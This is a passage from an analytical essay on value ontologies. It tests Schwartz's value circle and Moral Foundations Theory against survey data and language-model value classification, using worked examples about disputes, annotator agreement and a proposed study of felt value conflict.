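The pattern is weaker in the ValueEval data. Yeste and Rosso tested whether their best system more often confused values that are closer together on the nineteen-value circle. The correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant. After they adjusted for how often each value was involved in errors, it was −0.18, which is significant but small. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but it may be important that the models in the Russian study were given the names of the values and may have learned Schwartz's arrangement from texts about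 his theory, while DeBERTa learned from labelled sentences.

Both results suggest that neighbouring values are harder to tell apart in text, as the theory predicts, but neither shows that opposite values conflict. A model can confuse two values because people express them in similar words, and it can distinguish two values that don't conflict.

### Conflict pairs put to language models

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, start from the oppositions on the circle. They derive twelve conflict pairs from the ten values:

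```
power, achievement           with  universalism, benevolence          4 pairs
self-direction, stimulation  with  security, conformity, tradition    6 pairs
hedonism                     with  conformity, tradition              2 pairs
```

The researchers left out hedonism and security because they think hedonism's main tensions are with conformity and tradition. For each pair of values, they wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario, and GPT-4o turned these into 1,440 questions. In one scenario, a country plans a project that will give it power over its region but damage the environment in countries downstream. GPT-4o then rated how strongly the answers of ten language models expressed each value.

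The study measures the priorities that models express, not those of people. It also does not test whether the paired values conflict. Every scenario forces a choice between two values, and none of the twelve pairs contains neighbouring values for comparison, so even compatible values might have appeared to conflict.

The results matter here because a system that explains a disagreement may itself favour one side. The models' priorities changed considerably with the situation:

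- **Concrete cases:** Compared with their answers to a standard values questionnaire, all ten models gave more weight to benevolence and tradition in the scenarios, and nine gave less to power and conformity.
- **Roles:** Speaking for one side strengthened that side's value, and speaking for the other weakened it, in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.
- **Pressure:** When the models had to make an immediate choice, all ten gave more weight to security and less to hedonism.

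The models also resisted some prompts to criticise a value. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, none of the ten came to oppose self-direction or universalism, but all came to oppose power, tradition and four other values.

A museum guide built on such a model could present UserB's case well if someone asked it to. But if the museum had told it to act as a proud citizen of Turin, it might give a different answer about which visitor had the better argument. It would be safer to have the model describe each position and to ask each visitor for their own ranking.

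### Reasons, stability and consistency

The models in the Russian study gave reasons for their labels, which responds to the objection from supporters of ontologies that a model gives a curator no reason to inspect. One text says that people should study and acquire knowledge on their own. GLM-4.7-Flash correctly chose self-direction and explained that the text emphasises independence and personal growth through knowledge. This explanation is easier to understand than a chain of triggers, but it is also generated text and may not describe what led to the label.

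A defender of models could reply that an inspectable chain can still produce a bad label, as it did with the folk values. Developers can also judge a model by its record instead of its reasons. For example, Chetvergov and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labels 80% of universalism texts as benevolence. From this record, developers can tell how much to trust the model on universalism in general, but not whether it has misunderstood Ben.

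A model's performance can also vary with the wording of the prompt. When Yeste and Rosso tried four ways of asking chat models for values, the macro-F1 of Ministral 8B ranged from 0.087 to 0.177, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.037 to 0.091. Including definitions of the values helped three of the four models but not Qwen. Different models also make different mistakes. In the Russian study, SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism.

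Developers can reduce this variation by fixing the model and the wording, or by averaging several runs as Li and colleagues do. These steps make the answers more repeatable but not more accurate, so a fixed version of Granite would still confuse stimulation with hedonism.

A model that judges values and groups separately may be inconsistent, for example by finding conformity in a sentence but not conservation, the group it belongs to. The strict filter prevents this but lowers recall. It is simpler to ask the model only for the values and derive the groups from them by rule, as Yeste and Rosso did for the chat models. The results then always respect the hierarchy and no correct values are lost, although this method still needs the kind of rule that an ontology contains.

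### A model for the facts and a reasoner for the conclusions

This suggests a hybrid in which a language model fills in the facts and a reasoner draws the conclusions. Lazzari and colleagues' experiment with the Sandra reasoner combined the two in a similar way. For the dispute about cameras, a hybrid might work like this:

```
The model reads the messages and enters:
    Statement1   made by   Anna    value   SocietalSecurity
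    Statement2   made by   Ben     value   SelfDirectionAction

The reasoner adds:
    Statement1   concerns a value in Conservation
    Statement2   concerns a value in OpennessToChange

A query reports:
    The two statements appeal to opposed groups.
```

The model interprets the wording, which ontologies need thousands of triggers to do, and people can inspect the rest. If Ben says he meant his own safety, he or an editor can change one line and rerun the reasoner. The facts could also include each user's stance and ranking, written like the statements in the Value Awareness Engineering ontology.

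But the conclusions can't be more reliable than the facts, and a comparison needs two correct facts. In the Russian study, the models put a text in the right one of the four groups 82% of the time. If the models' errors on Anna's and Ben's statements were independent, they would get both groups right in about 67% of cases (0.82 × 0.82) and both exact values right in only 47% (0.683 × 0.683). These figures are probably optimistic, because real messages are likely to be harder to classify than the selected texts.

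A hybrid could limit the effect of a wrong first choice by also considering the model's second and third choices. When a model's first choice in the Russian study was a neighbour of the correct value, the correct value came second or third in 87.5% of cases. With three candidates for each user, the program would have nine combinations to check. On the same assumption of independence, the correct combination would be among them about 80% of the time (0.892 × 0.892).

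If all nine combinations gave the same result, the program could report it with more confidence, and if they differed, it could ask about the difference. Suppose the model's candidates for Anna were security, conformity and power, and those for Ben were self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Security and conformity are in the group opposed to openness to change, but power is not. The program would then only need to ask Anna whether she wants the cameras to keep people safe and orderly or to give the council more control.

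## Whether opposed value categories conflict in real people

A program that combined a language model with a reasoner could tell Anna and Ben that their messages appeal to opposed groups of values. This would help them only if people who care more about one group tend to care less about the other. Psychologists have tested this mostly with questionnaires, whose results are better evidence for a tendency across many people than for a conflict within any particular person.

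### How researchers found the circle

Most of the data come from two questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate values such as pleasure as guiding principles in their lives, from 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of extreme importance"), with −1 for values they oppose. The Portrait Value Questionnaire describes people with various goals, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, discuss the usual analysis, which runs roughly as follows:

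1. Average each person's ratings of all the items for a value, which gives ten scores per person.
2. Subtract the person's own mean from each score. Psychologists call this centring.
3. For each of the 45 pairs of values, calculate the correlation across everyone in the sample.
4. Draw a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones lie far apart.

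The method behind step 4, multidimensional scaling, arranges the points so that their distances match the order of the correlations as closely as possible. Stress measures the remaining mismatch. The ordinary version of the method does not force the points into a circle, so the fact that they usually form one, in roughly the order Schwartz predicted, is evidence for his theory.

Centring corrects for the way people use rating scales. Some agree with almost everything, so their raw ratings make them look devoted to every value at once. The scores below are invented, with four values instead of ten:

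| | Security | Self-direction | Power | Benevolence | Own mean | Security, centred | Self-direction, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Dora | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Emil | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Fay | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

On the raw ratings, security and self-direction correlate at +0.56, because Anna, Ben and Dora rate most things high and Emil and Fay rate most things low. On the centred scores, the correlation is −0.67. Both figures are right. People in this group who care more about security also tend to care more about self-direction, but those who put security above their other values tend to put self-direction below them.

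Dora ranks security and self-direction above the other two values, before and after centring. The negative correlation summarises the whole sample, so it doesn't rule her out. If an ontologist had turned the correlation into an axiom that nobody can give priority to both values, adding Dora would make the ontology inconsistent.

Centring the scores also produces part of the negative correlation. A person's centred scores always add up to zero, so if some are above zero, others must be below. If ten values varied equally and were all equally related, each pair would correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11, even if no two of them conflicted. With four values the correlation would be −1/3, half the correlation in the example.

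### Opposite values without centring

Borg and Bardi calculated the correlations between the ten values from raw ratings in six samples:

| Sample | People | Pairs with a positive correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 327 | 100% | .05 |
| British students of various subjects | 69 | 89% | −.16 |
| British residents | 2,261 | 96% | −.03 |
| US adults | 151 | 76% | −.24 |
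| Iranian students | 75 | 89% | −.33 |
| Residents of 29 European countries | 54,673 | 98% | −.04 |

In the European sample, which includes the British residents, at most one of the 45 pairs had a negative correlation, and it was close to zero. People who rated a value highly were on the whole no less likely to rate its opposite highly.

Maps drawn from these raw correlations still show the circle, because multidimensional scaling uses only the rank order of the correlations. Among the British psychology students, no correlations were negative, so even the values farthest apart on their map were positively related. Opposite positions on such a map therefore show only that two values are the least related, not that they conflict. Centring mainly makes the circle rounder. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, the stress (a measure of misfit) in the European sample was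 .045 for centred scores and .101 for raw ones.

Schwartz defends centring by arguing that trade-offs between values influence what people do, so researchers should measure relative importance. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) also emphasises the word "relative" when summarising his definition of values. On this view, the raw correlations reveal little about conflict, because people can rate every value as important until they have to choose between them.

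Borg and Bardi reply that values may guide people with high mean ratings more strongly in general. In the European data, people's mean ratings predicted well-being, such as having a sense of direction in life. Raw scores also had the strongest correlations with all eight outcomes they examined. Centring can change a finding considerably. In personality research they cite, power and agreeableness correlate at −.57 with centred ratings but only −.25 with raw ones. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre ratings.

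An ontologist has to decide which relation the opposition applies to. Centred scores reflect how people rank their values, so they give some support to the claim that people who rank security high tend to rank self-direction lower, but no support to the claim that people who hold one value do not hold the other. Applying the opposition to a relation like "holds", as in the five-line example with Anna, would contradict what most respondents report about themselves.

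### The circle within one person

A correlation across people need not describe what happens in anyone's mind. To study individuals, researchers use an unfolding model, which puts people and values on the same map. The more important a value is to a person, the closer the person's point lies to it. The program looks for positions that make the following sum as small as possible:

```
sum over all persons p and values v of  ( δ(p,v) − b·d(p,v) )²
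```

Here *δ* is the dissimilarity (the rating reversed, so that a high rating becomes a small number), *d* is the distance on the map, and *b* is a scaling factor.

The model cannot fit every possible set of priorities. Suppose four values lie at equal intervals on a circle, with security opposite self-direction and power opposite benevolence. Wherever a person is placed, the squared distances to security and self-direction have the same sum as those to power and benevolence. Dora would have to be closer to both security and self-direction than to either of the other two, which is impossible. Anna and Ben fit the model because each can be placed near one value and far from its opposite.

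In an earlier study with Schwartz, Borg and Bardi applied this model to centred ratings from the first five samples in the table. The values formed a circle in every sample, largely in the predicted order, and the model represented most individuals well. This fit supports Schwartz's claim that the structure exists within people and not just in averages, but it doesn't justify an axiom, which would have to hold for everyone.

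In their 2016 paper, Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw ratings. The values again lay almost on a plane, but representing the people required a third dimension, mostly to capture their mean ratings. In every sample, the four groups of values were opposed exactly as the theory predicts, while the ten individual values mostly followed the predicted order. This favours stating oppositions between groups, as ValueNet does, rather than between individual values.

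*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13 samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 children and adolescents who reported their values at least twice. A value profile counts as incoherent if it gives similar importance to opposite values or different importance to neighbouring ones. The less coherent a child's first profile was, the more the child's values changed later. This link was stronger when the researchers measured coherence against the typical structure in the child's own sample than when they measured it against Schwartz's circle.

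Daniel and colleagues take this as evidence that incoherence drives people to change, which would mean that opposed values do conflict. Careless answers could produce the same pattern, though, since a child who ticks boxes at random will have an odd profile now and a different one next year. Under either explanation, designers should be cautious about applying an opposition axiom to a teenager's profile, and should expect the profile to go out of date.

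The best evidence for conflict within people may come from changes over time. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) reports four longitudinal studies. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values also became slightly more important, and conflicting ones became less important. Centring alone can't explain this, because it doesn't favour compatible values over conflicting ones. Daniel and colleagues also cite experiments on reaction times, memory and brain activity that agree with the circle. Other research they cite found that people who gave similar importance to very different values tended to feel conflicted.

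So Dora may find her priorities uncomfortable, but she can still have them. The feeling of conflict is even a reason to represent people like her. A user torn between two values might welcome help, and a program could not give it if its axioms ruled out holding both.

### Countries and questionnaires

*Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* (2025) says that researchers have confirmed Schwartz's circular model of values in more than 100 countries. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* (2024) also found the circle in newer survey data from 1,523 people in Switzerland and 1,149 in the United Kingdom. The map of values across people had a low stress, a measure of misfit, of .056, and the unfolding model also produced a circle with all ten values.

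Some of the exceptions follow a pattern. In 2012, Holger Steinmetz and colleagues combined 318 studies and sorted the countries into eight clusters. In two of the clusters, one consisting of Eastern European surveys, the values formed a single line instead of the circle, with universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security at one end and power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction at the other.

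On that line, security and self-direction are still opposed, but conservation and self-transcendence now share the same opposites. De Giorgis and colleagues link UserA's patriotism in the gallery scenario to both groups, so in ValueNet it has two sets of opposing motivations, only one of which includes UserB's self-direction. If the visitors came from these clusters, both parts of patriotism would instead be opposed to self-direction. An axiom about the two axes is therefore riskier across countries than one that only separates security from self-direction. Daniel and colleagues note that researchers attribute some deviations to chance and others to cultural differences in what values mean.

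The agreement between countries is also partly due to the questionnaires. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, point out that the evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires based on the theory. Such questionnaires can still fail to produce a circle, as the two clusters show, but they provide little evidence about the many values they leave out. This evidence does not support any claim that ValueNet's folk values, such as punctuality, have opposites.

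### How many moral foundations there are

Moral Foundations Theory has a different kind of opposition, between a value and its violation, which its questionnaires are not designed to test. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) made sure that the items for each foundation covered both virtues and vices, so wanting to reward merit and wanting to punish cheats both count towards proportionality. Because the theory defines the Care foundation partly by its opposition to Harm, an ontologist can state that opposition as an axiom without survey evidence, but only as a fact about the theory.

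The data do provide evidence about which categories there should be. The original questionnaire measured five foundations with 30 items. Its developers found that five factors (groups of items that people tend to answer alike) fitted the answers better than one or two. Atari and colleagues report that the fit was still well below the usual standards in later studies. One British study suggested only two factors, compassion and traditionalism. A shortened version of the questionnaire failed a test of comparability across 27 countries.

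Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached a more favourable result with the same short version. They analysed data from 30 societies and found support for at least five foundations, although the link between items and foundations differed between WEIRD and other societies. Atari and colleagues object to dividing societies into these two groups because societies differ by degree.

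A new questionnaire, narrowed from 116 items to 36, measures six moral foundations with six items each. It was tested in 25 populations. Its main change was to split fairness into equality and proportionality, a split examined in 3,902 people from 19 countries. Scores on the two had a slightly positive average correlation of .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. If equality and proportionality were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be negative.

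An axiom that equality is the opposite of proportionality would therefore be wrong about most people, although the two colleagues who argue over the bonus scheme seem to represent that opposition. A questionnaire item on whether people who work together should share the rewards equally, even if some worked harder, helps to explain this. Answers to it had a slightly negative link (−.16) with the proportionality factor. People can value both principles in general and still have to choose between them when someone divides the money. Chhogyal and colleagues define conflict as holding between two values over a particular action, which describes this better than a fixed opposition between categories.

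Another item gives some support to De Giorgis's doubts about treating Cheating as the opposite of fairness. Feeling good when cheats get caught had a link of only .29 with proportionality, compared with .72 for thinking that hard-working people should have more money. It also had a link of .20 with loyalty.

Countries can be compared only if people with the same level of concern answer the items in the same way. Atari and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of the items' baseline answer levels differed between countries, with 25% as the acceptable limit. Loyalty narrowly passed at 24.6%, and purity failed at 39.5%. Answers to an item about treating the body like a temple varied the most. If a program classified everyone above a fixed purity score as strongly committed, part of the difference it found between, for example, Argentinian and Japanese visitors could come from the wording.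 PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports the researchers' warning that they reached only people educated enough to complete surveys online.

The relations between foundations also vary between countries. Atari and others earlier found two separate clusters in the United States, with care and fairness in one and loyalty, authority and purity in the other. In Iran, all the foundations were more closely connected. An ontology that treated the American clusters as opposed would misdescribe Iranians and probably many Americans. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives prioritize care and especially equality, while conservatives consider all six foundations important. A conservative and a progressive who disagree may thus both care about harm but weigh loyalty or authority differently, and a program that looked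 only for opposed categories would miss that difference.

### When choices and stated reasons differ

Questionnaires cover people's values in general. A system for a town council would more likely have residents' choices and their written comments on them, and the two can lead to different conclusions. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) examined a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In spring 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them gave reasons for at least one choice. Annotators had marked the values in these reasons.

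The researchers concentrated on the five most common values and estimated each person's ranking in two ways. To use the reasons, they counted how often the person mentioned each value. To use the choices, they first listed which values were relevant to which option, counting a value if at least 20 reasons from all participants linked it to that option. A value's score was then the total number of points that the person gave to its options. The third column below applies this rule to the average points for each option, and the last two show the average rankings that the researchers found:

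| Value | Relevant options | Score from average points | Rank from choices | Rank from reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 6 | 93 | 1 | 2 |
| Nature and landscape | 5 | 83 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperation | 4 | 65 | 3 | 5 |
| Self-determination | 3 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Leadership | 3 | 60 | 5 | 1 |

(The last two values did not differ reliably in the ranking from choices, and neither did the second and third or the fourth and fifth in the ranking from reasons.)

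Leadership, which means that someone takes charge and provides clarity, came last by the choice method and first by the other. This doesn't show that the residents contradicted themselves, because the choice method gives a value more credit for being relevant to many options than for being the main reason for one. Cost-effectiveness came first for everyone under that method because it was relevant to every option. About three-quarters of the mentions of leadership concerned a single option, the most popular of the six, in which the municipality takes the lead.

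For individuals, the ranking based on choices and the ranking based on reasons were on average 8.0 apart on a scale from 0 to 20. A pair of values adds 2 to this distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if only one ranking ties the two values. If someone gave no reasons, every pair would be tied in their reasons ranking, which would then be 10 away from any strict ranking. Liscio and colleagues note that people who wrote little tended to have many ties and large distances, so some of the apparent conflict between choices and reasons probably came from missing reasons.

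It is also hard to say which ranking is right. Two people who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both completed. Where they agreed, a method that combined choices and reasons but gave priority to the reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as a method that used choices alone. Using reasons alone worked about as well as the combined method. However, the judges had also read the reasons, so these results partly measure whether the program used the same evidence as they did.

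Liscio and colleagues trust residents' reasons more than their choices, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as relevant when they deliberate. They acknowledge that Haidt, a founder of Moral Foundations Theory, argues that moral choices rest on intuition rather than deliberation. If he is right, a resident may choose first and find a respectable reason for the choice afterwards.

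An ontology's opposition axiom is hard to apply because the source of the data can determine which two values are compared. A program that took a resident's top value from her choices might compare cost-effectiveness with another resident's self-determination. If it used her reasons instead, it might compare leadership with self-determination and report a conflict. Yet leadership and self-determination are less opposed than they look, since the annotators found self-determination in 35 reasons for the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and leadership in 40 reasons for the one in which residents act themselves.

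### What an opposition axiom could state

Schwartz's defenders can reply that the theory never ruled out people like Dora. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) summarises the theory's central claim as being about behaviour, with an act that expresses one value "likely" to challenge or block the opposite values. The mistake would then be the ontologist's, for turning "likely" into "always". ValueNet's axiom does not contain this mistake because it places no limit on what a person may value, but this also means that it supports no conclusion about Dora, Anna or Ben.

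A developer who wants conclusions about people might add an axiom like this:

```
(givesPriorityTo some Conservation) DisjointWith
(givesPriorityTo some OpennessToChange)
```

But Dora's priorities would contradict it. The probabilistic logic in DEGARI 2.0, the SPICE project's reasoning tool for museums, allows exceptions, and could instead state that people who rate one value above the average typically rate its opposite below it. The probability depends on the correlation *r*. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the share of people above average on one value who are below average on the other is:

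```
share = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π
```

With *r* = −.33, the most negative raw correlation that Borg and Bardi found in any sample, the share is 61%. With −.04, the most negative in the European sample, it is 51%, barely above chance. Centred scores would give higher figures, but even a correlation of −.5 would leave one exception in three. A museum guide that knew only that UserA cares about security should therefore ask about self-direction instead of inferring the answer.

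An inference about two people is weaker still. Suppose Anna does rank security first and Ben self-direction. The studies of the circle measured how people rate values, not whether two people with opposite priorities disagree about park cameras more often than two with similar priorities. If an ontology records only that these groups of values tend to oppose each other, an AI system could use the circle to choose which question to ask Anna and Ben first, then judge from their answers whether their values conflict.

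## How a value ontology could be checked against people

Researchers need to ask people like Anna and Ben whether a system's questions help them understand their disagreement. Builders of value ontologies have mostly checked other things, such as whether the ontology contains contradictions or whether a program's labels match human readers' labels for the same texts.

### Checks on the ontology itself

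Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues checked their Value Awareness Engineering ontology with standard tools. They used Pellet, a reasoner, to check for contradictions and OOPS!, an online scanner, to check for common design faults, such as a circular class hierarchy. They also made sure that the ontology could represent the answers to seven competency questions, such as how norms affect agents.

An ontology that fails such checks is of little use, but one that passes them all can still be false. For example, its main axiom could be that everyone who values security dislikes music. Pellet would find no contradiction, OOPS! would find no circularity, and a query for what security-minded people dislike would return an answer.

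The researchers' case studies go a little further, because they compare the ontology with theories that other people wrote. The ontology can, without contradiction, express rival theories of how norms relate to values. This makes it a good common language, but it also means that successfully encoding a theory is no evidence for it. The number of axioms needed per concept fell from 100 in the first case study to 52 and then 25, which the researchers take as a sign that the core vocabulary is reusable. They leave testing in a simulated or working system to future work.

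They also plan to try SHACL, a World Wide Web Consortium language for checking data against stated requirements. SHACL does not make the open-world assumption, so it could reject the toaster that holds ObeyingTheLaw, whereas an OWL reasoner would conclude that the toaster is a person. But SHACL could not detect that someone had entered the wrong value for Anna.

### What readers see in a text

Comparing a program's labels with those of annotators tests whether the program interprets a text as other readers do, not whether it identifies the speaker's own values. If a debating club told Ben to defend the park cameras, every annotator might label his speech "security". A program that chose the same label would get a perfect score, even though Ben ranks freedom above security.

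Readers also disagree with each other. In the Russian study of Schwartz's values, both annotators confirmed the label for only 61% of the texts, and the two judges of the Dutch energy survey agreed on 45% of their comparisons. Some annotators doubt their own labels. In De Giorgis and Gangemi's table for their Reddit entries, one annotator was "not confident" about 94 of 157 entries (they write "almost half" in the text), and another about only 6 of 302.

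Percentages can make agreement look better than it is, because two people who rarely use a label agree on most texts just by leaving it out. Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two annotators each labeled one text in ten "security" at random, they would agree on 82% of the texts (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

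Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, had five computer science students label 50 of the reasons that residents gave in the Dutch energy survey. Fleiss's kappa was 0.51 for the topic of a reason but only 0.01 for its values, so the students agreed on values hardly more often than by chance. This may understate their agreement, because Fleiss's kappa normally assumes one label per text and the students could choose several values. They could also choose several emotions, the only other task with a kappa near zero. The students also had 54 values to choose from, which the researchers later merged into 20, and were instructed to follow their own perspective.

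The researchers then tried to predict each student's labels instead of one answer for all students. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which values a reason expressed. In some runs, the model also received the student's annotations of the text's sentiment, emotions, arguments and topic. In others, it also received similar texts with the student's annotations and value labels. The table gives the F1 scores for two cases: when the model had no information about the student, and when it had all four kinds of annotation for the text and for nine similar texts.

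| Student | No information | All four kinds of annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .29 |
| 2 | .24 | .38 |
| 3 | .23 | .30 |
| 4 | .22 | .34 |
| 5 | .23 | .44 |

The average rose from .22 to .35. Examples with only one kind of annotation helped little, even though they also included the student's value labels. Student 5 knew the task better than the others, so the method may work best for people who already think in such categories. Dobrinoiu and colleagues worry that AI systems would then serve people with more predictable patterns better than others.

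The experiment does not establish that the model learned how each student reads, because knowing a text's topic and arguments might help it predict anyone's labels. Researchers could check this by giving the model one student's annotations and scoring its answers against another student's values, but the paper reports no such test. If the scores stayed the same, the improvement would not depend on whose annotations the model was given.

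Even a perfect version would predict how readers interpret a message, not what its author meant. That could still help in a dispute, for instance by warning Anna that Ben will probably take her message about safety as a wish for control.

### Word lists and their authors' questionnaires

To test whether a text reveals its author's values, researchers need separate information about those values. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, collected writing and survey answers from 767 people online. The participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. They also completed the Schwartz Value Survey.

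Software then found 16 themes in the essays on values, such as faith, work and honesty, by grouping words that tended to occur together. Most of the links between these themes and the survey scores made sense. People who used more religious words, for example, tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But the links were weak. Most of the correlations the researchers report are at least .1 in size, and only a few reach .2.

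In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues started from Schwartz's theory instead. Experts assigned words to his ten values, and the researchers kept the 1,068 that also tended to occur together in real texts. They assumed that people write more often about what matters to them, whether they want it or fear its absence, so both "safe" and "danger" count towards security.

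Ponizovskiy and colleagues applied the dictionary to Boyd's essays and to the Facebook posts of people who had completed the same survey. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, applied it to stories by people who had completed the Portrait Value Questionnaire. They also give averages for the earlier study:

| Texts | People | Average correlation between a value's words and its questionnaire score |
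|---|---|---|
| Essays on values and the past week | 767 | .16 |
| Facebook posts | 1,339 | .07 |
| Stories about a good experience and a great challenge | 106 | .07 |
| Seven memories central to the writer's life | 152 | .12 |
| Stories in response to ambiguous prompts | 150 | .01 |

For individual values, the significant correlations ranged from .12 to .31 in the essays (seven of the ten values) and from .10 to .16 on Facebook (six values). If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .31 means that about 60% of the people who use a value's words more than average also rate that value above average. With a correlation of .12, the share is 54%, and with no correlation, it would be 50%.

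Security, power and conformity had no significant match in either the essays or the Facebook posts. The result for security is especially bad for a program that looks for oppositions, because people who used more security words tended to score higher on self-direction, which belongs to the opposed group. Stimulation also belongs to that group, and in Fischer and colleagues' smallest sample, security words correlated at .24 with ratings of stimulation but only .05 with ratings of security. A program that used these words to place Anna on Schwartz's circle could easily put her on Ben's side.

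Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that writing openly about security or power is a sign of independence, because people feel less encouraged to express these values in public. The word list may also be at fault, because it counts words about danger towards security, and a climber who loves risk uses those words too.

The researchers also compared the order of each person's ten values in the text with the order in the questionnaire. The average correlation was .41 for the essays, but much of that came from priorities most people share, such as ranking benevolence near the top. After the researchers removed the average profile, the correlation fell to .20 for the essays and .10 for Facebook. In an earlier study they cite, ratings by someone close to the person reached .66 on the same measure. A museum guide would therefore learn far more about Ben's values by asking his sister than by counting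 his words.

Boyd and colleagues blame the questionnaire for the weak links, because it offers people only the values that its designers thought of. In their own words, many people might say "to work hard" or "be a good mother". The 16 themes from the essays on values were linked to 14 of 27 themes in the essays about the past week, while the survey scores were linked to only 6. This is some evidence for the researchers' view, but 16 themes have more chances of a link than ten scores do, and the same people wrote both essays, so their habits of style could create links. A low correlation between texts and questionnaires shows that at least one of them misses something, but it doesn't show which one.

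ValueNet's triggers include word senses and frames, so these results don't apply to them directly. But researchers could test the triggers for Schwartz's ten values on the same essays by correlating what the detector finds with the writers' survey scores.

### Four claims that need separate tests

The claim that a value ontology "works" for people combines at least four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

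| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** the categories include what people care about. | Ask people what matters to them, and let them place each answer in a category or reject all the categories. | Many answers fit nowhere. |
| **Detection:** the triggers pick out values that the speaker holds. | Run the detector on people's texts and show the writers the labels. | Writers accept these labels no more often than labels from someone else's text. |
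| **Opposition:** the stated oppositions match conflicts that people feel. | Compare disputes between people who hold opposed values with other disputes. | People feel a conflict of values equally often in both. |
| **Acceptance:** users accept the system's account of their dispute. | Show both users several accounts without revealing which one the system produced. | They choose its account no more often than a generic one. |

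De Giorgis and Gangemi's evaluation of the folk values mixes how well the categories cover what people value with how often a detector finds them in text. A detector that responds to almost every sentence makes the categories look useful even if nobody cares about them. It is better to let people sort their own answers into the categories. An ontologist can easily put "be a good mother" under benevolence, but a mother may feel that this leaves out what she meant.

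The test of acceptance needs a generic account for comparison because people readily agree with vague descriptions of themselves. Anna and Ben might both agree that they care deeply about their town, but that explains nothing. Acceptance is also weak evidence that the ontology behind an account is correct. Both gallery visitors would probably agree that one of them puts the country first and the other puts life first, even if an editor had classified self-preservation wrongly and the opposition axioms had not been used to produce the account.

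### A study of opposition and felt conflict

The opposition claim is the one that matters most for reasoning about disputes, and the evidence on the circle concerns how people rate values, not how they experience a disagreement. A direct test could run as follows:

1. Recruit 400 residents and form 200 pairs who disagree about a local question, such as the park cameras. Each person belongs to only one pair.
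2. Give each person the definitions of Schwartz's values and ask which one matters most to their position. This avoids errors from triggers.
3. Let the program record whether the two values belong to opposed groups, and keep the result secret.
4. Let each pair talk for a quarter of an hour. Then ask both people privately whether they disagree mainly because different things matter to them, because they expect different effects, or because they mean different things by the same words.
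5. Count a felt conflict if both say that different things matter to them.

The questions are about one dispute rather than life in general, because values can relate to each other differently within a single situation. Fischer and colleagues cite research by Ewa Skimina and others in which power and hedonism were positively correlated across people but unrelated within particular situations.

Suppose the study gave these results (the numbers are invented):

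| | Felt conflict | No felt conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from opposed groups | 36 | 42 | 78 |
| Other values | 24 | 98 | 122 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Of the 78 pairs that the program flagged, 36 felt a conflict, so its precision is 46%. Its recall is 60%, because it flagged 36 of the 60 pairs who felt a conflict. Those 60 are out of 200 pairs, a base rate of 30%. Flagging pairs at random would therefore give a precision of about 30%, so the oppositions are informative. But more than half of the program's warnings are false, and it classifies 134 of the 200 pairs correctly, while a program that never reported a conflict would classify 140 correctly.

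Precision also depends on how common felt conflicts are. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of pairs without a felt conflict that the program flags anyway (here 42/140, or 30%) and *b* the base rate, then:

```
precision = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) )
```

With the same *r* and *f*, the results for three base rates are:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 60% | 75% |

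The same ontology could therefore look poor in a help app, where most quarrels may come from misunderstandings, and good in a debate about abortion. Researchers should report *r* and *f* as well as precision. If the oppositions were unrelated to felt conflict, *r* and *f* would differ only by chance. Here they differ by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points for 200 pairs.

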